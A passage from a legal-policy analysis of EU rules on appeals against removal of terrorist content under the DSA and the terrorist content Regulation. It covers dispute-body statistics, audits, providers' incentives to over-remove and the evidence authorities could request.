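Article 20(6) requires supervision and also bans purely automated decisions. Having a few experts monitor the error rate of a model that decides all complaints would meet only the first requirement, because the model alone would decide every complaint the experts didn't look at. A platform may still have a model summarise the complaint and recommend an outcome, as long as a person plays a real part in the decision. If the person accepts every recommendation after a few seconds, the CJEU's reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the decision is still automated.

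The article doesn't define "qualified" either, though someone who can't read Kurdish is hardly qualified to decide a complaint about a Kurdish news report. It also doesn't bar the person who removed a post from deciding the complaint about it.

A user can also take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21 of the DSA, whether or not she has complained to the platform first. A national regulator certifies the body, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.

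| | Terrorist content Regulation, Article 10 | DSA, Article 20 | DSA, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The provider, with no rule on staff | The platform, under qualified staff and not by automation alone | A certified independent body |
| What users can contest | Removals through specific measures | Removals, reduced visibility, suspensions, lost income and refusals to act on a notice | The same decisions as under Article 20 |
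| Time limit for complaining | Not stated | At least six months | Not stated |
| Time limit for deciding | Two weeks | None, but the platform must be "timely" | 90 days, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes |
| Effect of a decision for the user | The provider must restore the post | The platform must reverse its decision | Not binding, but the platform must engage in good faith |

A large platform that an authority has designated as exposed to terrorist content has to follow both complaint rules, so it must involve a person in deciding complaints and has two weeks to decide them. Only Article 10 applies to a small exposed provider, which could try to decide complaints automatically. It would have trouble defending this under Article 5(3), particularly if it used the same tool that had removed the posts.

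### What the dispute bodies found

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that year the Centre, one of the certified bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions, mostly about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In 72% of them it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. It reviewed the content in the remaining nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Nearly 600 of the reviewed cases concerned removed posts, and the Centre overturned 52% of those removals.

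Counting default decisions as defeats for the platforms would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%, but such decisions are not evidence about the quality of moderation. The same problem affects the highest figure from another body, User Rights in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, where Eder and Russo work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded. In disputes about restricted content where the platform should have supplied that content, User Rights made 66% of its decisions on missing information, nearly all of them in the user's favour. Where it reviewed the legal substance, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases.

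Even these lower rates cover only the disputes that users took to an outside body, so they don't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole. They also don't measure how well the platforms' own complaint procedures work, because some of these users may not have tried them.

Very few of the disputes concern terrorism. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 36 removals under the platforms' rules on dangerous organisations and individuals and overturned 22, or 61%. If the 36 cases were a random sample, the true overturn rate could be from about 45% to 75%. The Centre also reviewed 21 posts that platforms had left up despite reports under the same rules, and disagreed with the platforms' decisions in nine cases.

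The Centre judges posts by the platforms' own policies and doesn't take disputes about illegal content. Its 22 reversals therefore don't show how often platforms mistake lawful posts for terrorist content in the legal sense. A user who wants a ruling on the legal definition needs a different body or a court.

Complainants who win don't always get their posts back, because the decisions aren't binding. According to Eder and colleagues, TikTok's final treatment of the disputed content matched the outcome at User Rights in almost 90% of cases, compared with around 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they asked for 69% of the time with TikTok and less than 7% of the time with Meta.

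Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could use the bodies' reasoning to adjust their systems and train their moderators. Correcting individual decisions would then also help prevent later errors. But when a platform doesn't send the content, the body issues a default decision without analysing the post, so the platform can't learn anything about its filter from losing. YouTube explained its lack of cooperation by saying that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since reached a data-sharing agreement.

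### Whether complaints could replace earlier checks

These procedures can replace human checks before removal only if wronged users learn of the removal and complain, someone then takes a fresh look, and the delay does little harm. A provider might still argue for relying on them, with the filter removing whatever it flags and people reviewing only the removals that users contest. This would save a great deal of work, since reviewers would spend no time on removals that nobody minds. They would also hear from the user, who often knows better than anyone why she posted something.

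FRA heard in its interviews that some providers may not tell users when they remove a post. Others put a label where the post was, without naming the rule it broke, or send a brief message that is easy to overlook. The DSA requires a statement of reasons, but under the terrorist content Regulation users have to ask for the reasons. After a removal order, the authority can forbid the provider from telling the user anything for six weeks, and then for six more. Some interviewees said that authorities use this power regularly.

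Many who do know will not complain. In Germany, users contested only about one in 250 removals under specific measures in 2025. According to FRA, some people in migrant communities instead change their wording to get past moderation, or stop posting on certain subjects, because they fear seeming to support terrorism. Providers may also immediately block a user's whole account for a terrorism-related violation, which can make the complaint form hard to reach.

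Reviewing a complaint may add nothing to the original decision. FRA's interviewees said that at some providers the person who removed the post also decides the complaint. At others, the same tool decides again, after training on the same data. If the tool receives only the content it has already assessed, it will normally produce the same result.

Even a new reviewer can't consider facts that the user has no way to supply. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeal systems don't let EU users fully explain their case or provide evidence, according to *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA*. MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026) reports that the action against Meta was still ongoing in February 2026.

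Some evidence from User Rights suggests that explanations matter. At the start of a dispute, the platform receives the user's explanation and can correct its decision without waiting for a ruling. Platforms did so in 35.8% of the cases that User Rights completed. They may have learned something from the explanation, reviewed the case properly for the first time, or wanted to avoid a dispute.

Some complaints are never reviewed. FRA heard of providers that keep an appeal in the queue for a limited time, such as 48 hours, and then close it without restoring the post. For removals under specific measures, this breaks Article 10, which requires the provider to examine all complaints. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 20(6) of the DSA, because the complaint is decided automatically when the time runs out. Unanswered complaints may be common on some services. At X, three in four complaints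 in the second half of 2025 received no decision, though the reason is unclear.

Delay does the most harm to posts about current events, and a livestream restored later has lost its live audience. One provider's expert told FRA that after six months offline, "the story is dead, the website is dead, the organisation is dead". Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and users who complain to the platform first wait even longer.

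These losses multiply. Suppose that 80% of wronged users notice the removal, 10% of those complain, reviewers decide 70% of the complaints correctly, and half of the restored posts are still useful to anyone. If the filter that flagged 9,999 harmless posts among 10 million removed them all, complaints would restore about 280 of them while they were still useful. If every user noticed and complained, that number would rise to about 3,500, a little over a third of the harmless posts.

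A provider can reasonably rely on complaints to correct mistaken removals when tests have found very few mistakes for that kind of content and a delay in restoring it matters little, as with complete copies of old propaganda films with no added words. For news reports and other posts whose category depends on context, the provider has to prevent more mistakes before removing anything.

### Whether authorities can judge the safeguards

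When users don't reveal a filter's errors, an outside authority has to look for them. The authority judges an exposed provider's capacity for human oversight, and must also check that the provider's measures take full account of users' freedom of expression, as Article 5(3) requires.

FRA asked officials with this responsibility how they would carry it out. Some said fundamental rights would be integral to their assessment. Others said their national legal framework did not provide for monitoring effects on rights, or doubted that they had the training to assess matters such as discrimination. One said, "We are not experts in that area; we implement the regulation."

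But the Regulation itself requires the authority to assess those rights. It applies directly in every member state, so the lack of a matching national rule is a weak excuse for not doing so. Article 13 also requires states to give their authorities sufficient resources and requires the authorities to respect fundamental rights fully in their work.

The lack of training is a more serious difficulty, though it affects only part of the task. Authorities need legal expertise to decide whether a rule on praise is too broad, but not to find out that moderators have 15 seconds per video or that none of them reads Kurdish. The Dutch evaluators complain that authorities lack a framework for assessing specific measures. This may be easier to address than it looks, since authorities could begin with the facts that need the least interpretation.

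The same official suggested that users could take violations of their rights to court. By the end of 2024, FRA had found no case in any member state of a user or provider challenging a decision under the Regulation in a national court. Some officials saw this as a sign that authorities order the removal only of clear terrorist content. Outside experts replied that many people don't know they can object.

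Authorities can also approve decisions without properly checking them. When an authority orders a provider in another member state to remove an item, the authority in the provider's country may examine the order and cancel it if it seriously or manifestly infringes the Regulation or fundamental rights. One official responsible for these checks reported not always opening the file to see the content, and described this as a matter of trust between European states. None of the officials FRA interviewed who had experience of such checks knew of an order that had been cancelled as a result.

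FRA also reports that providers tend to trust the authorities' assessment, while some authorities count on providers to object. If each relies on the other, an item can be removed without anyone having seriously questioned whether it is terrorist content.

### Which mistake costs the provider more

Platforms face some legal risk if they remove too much content, although one expert told FRA that "there's no legal risk for platforms if they over-censor." Article 18 of the terrorist content Regulation requires states to set penalties for inadequate safeguards under Article 5(3) and for breaches of the complaint rules. Recital 45 adds that penalties should not encourage the removal of material that isn't terrorist content. Article 14(4) of the DSA also requires providers to enforce their own terms diligently and with due regard to freedom of expression.

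Providers still face much greater risk for removing content late than for removing it wrongly. The Regulation requires fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for a provider that systematically or persistently misses the one-hour deadline for removal orders. It sets no comparable figure for wrongful removals. An authority can prove a missed deadline with two timestamps, but to prove that safeguards are inadequate it needs evidence about thousands of decisions, and only the provider holds most of that evidence. A provider also has reason to avoid removal orders, because an authority can designate it as exposed after two final orders in a year.

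The effect on a filter's threshold can be large. In the earlier example, a missed terrorist post did 30 units of harm and a wrongful removal did 10. If human review isn't available, the provider should remove a post when the probability that it is terrorist content exceeds 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. Suppose the provider bears all 30 units of harm from a missed post, through fines and bad publicity, but only 0.1 units of the harm from a wrongful removal. It would then serve its own interest by removing posts with a probability above 0.1 / (0.1 + 30), or about 0.3%, which means that near the threshold it would remove about 300 posts to catch one terrorist post.

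Some officials told FRA that a provider's business model would discourage it from removing too much content, since platforms earn money from what people post. This incentive probably gives popular accounts some protection. It gives much less to a refugee with 40 followers who shares a news clip in Arabic, because the platform loses almost no revenue if she leaves.

An authority could penalise a provider that doesn't measure its wrongful removals, or that knows of a recurring fault and doesn't fix it. Neither penalty would punish an honest mistake about a difficult post. Fining a provider for each wrongful removal would be a poor remedy, because the provider might leave propaganda up to avoid the fines.

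### What auditors have said about moderation

Article 37 of the DSA also requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the audit report must include recommendations, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. Nineteen providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024.

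The auditors gave every company except Wikipedia a negative overall opinion, but found that the companies complied with more than 85% of the requirements on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. A company received a negative opinion if it broke even one mandatory rule, so the overall opinion reveals little about moderation. The findings on individual articles of the Act are more useful.

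According to the consultancy KPMG, the rules on content moderation attracted the most negative opinions in the second round of audits, which the companies published in late 2025. KPMG singles out complaint handling under Article 20 and the rules on trusted flaggers and misuse of the service. This is consistent with what FRA heard about complaints. However, a negative opinion on Article 20 could concern anything from a complaint form that is hard to find to complaints decided by software alone. The audit that X (2024) published lists each paragraph of Article 20 separately, including 20(6), so an authority can look up which one a platform failed.

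Audits can leave open whether a platform meets the duties that are in dispute. Meta (2024) reported that its first auditor did not find it fully non-compliant with any of the 54 provisions assessed. The auditor reached no conclusion on 14 others because the Commission was already investigating them. The rules on complaints may well have been among the 14, since the Commission's later finding against Meta concerned its appeal systems.

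DSA Observatory notes that auditors also relied partly on benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. A platform could meet such a benchmark by following its own procedure and publishing an error rate, even if nobody outside the company had looked at the removed posts. Because these audits cover duties under the DSA, an authority can't treat a positive opinion as proof that a provider complies with Article 5(3) of the terrorist content Regulation.

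### Evidence an authority could ask for

To check whether a safeguard is effective, an authority can start with the Regulation's wording and ask for evidence on each term. The table lists evidence the authority could request and the answers that should make it doubt the safeguard.

| Legal word | Evidence that gives it content | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Accuracy" (Article 5(3)) | The share of wrong removals in a random sample, judged by the legal definition and by people who know the context | The provider knows only how often its reviewers agree with its software |
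| "Avoid the removal" (Article 5(3)) | How many harmless posts reviewers cleared before removal, and how long the others stayed offline | Corrections happen only after complaints |
| "Verification" (Article 5(3)) | How often reviewers confirm flags on planted harmless posts | They confirm news reports as readily as propaganda |
| "Oversight" (Article 5(3)) | A log of errors, the resulting changes to the filter, and the name of a person who can stop it | Staff restore posts but never change a rule |
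| "Capacity" (recital 24) | Reviewers and minutes per item in each language, limits on escalation, and the longest queue in the last crisis | A worldwide total of moderators |
| "Non-discriminatory" (Article 5(3)(d)) | Rates of wrongful removal by language and region | A single average |
| "Diligent" (Article 5(3)(d)) | The dates on which the provider discovered each recurring fault and corrected it | The provider has known of a fault for months |
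| "True purpose" (Article 1(3)) | The information that the software and the reviewer receive about each post | The clip alone, without its caption |
| "Expeditiously" (Article 10) | The share of users informed, the time to a decision, who decides, and how many complaints close unexamined | A timer closes complaints |
| "Effective" (Article 5(3)) | The number of wrongful removals with the safeguard and without it | The two numbers are almost the same |

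The comparison in the last row is feasible if the provider records both the filter's proposal and the final outcome for each post. In the running example, the filter alone wrongly removes 9,999 posts, and reviewers who confirm half of the false flags reduce that to about 5,000. The Regulation doesn't specify whether that is enough, so the authority has to decide, taking into account how serious the provider's exposure is and what the provider can afford. The authority can also ask for a better figure in the next annual report.

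A provider that doesn't collect these figures can't easily use their absence as a defence. Article 5(5) requires it to report on the measures it takes to comply with Article 5(3), and states must also have penalties for inadequate reporting. If the report doesn't settle whether those measures comply, the authority may rely on "other objective factors", which could include audit findings, the decisions of dispute bodies and its own check of removed posts.

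The authority must also describe the specific measures in its annual report under Article 8, unless doing so would endanger investigations or national security. If the report included the evidence the authority asked for and the results it accepted, other providers would know what to prepare, and users would have a standard to cite when they complain.
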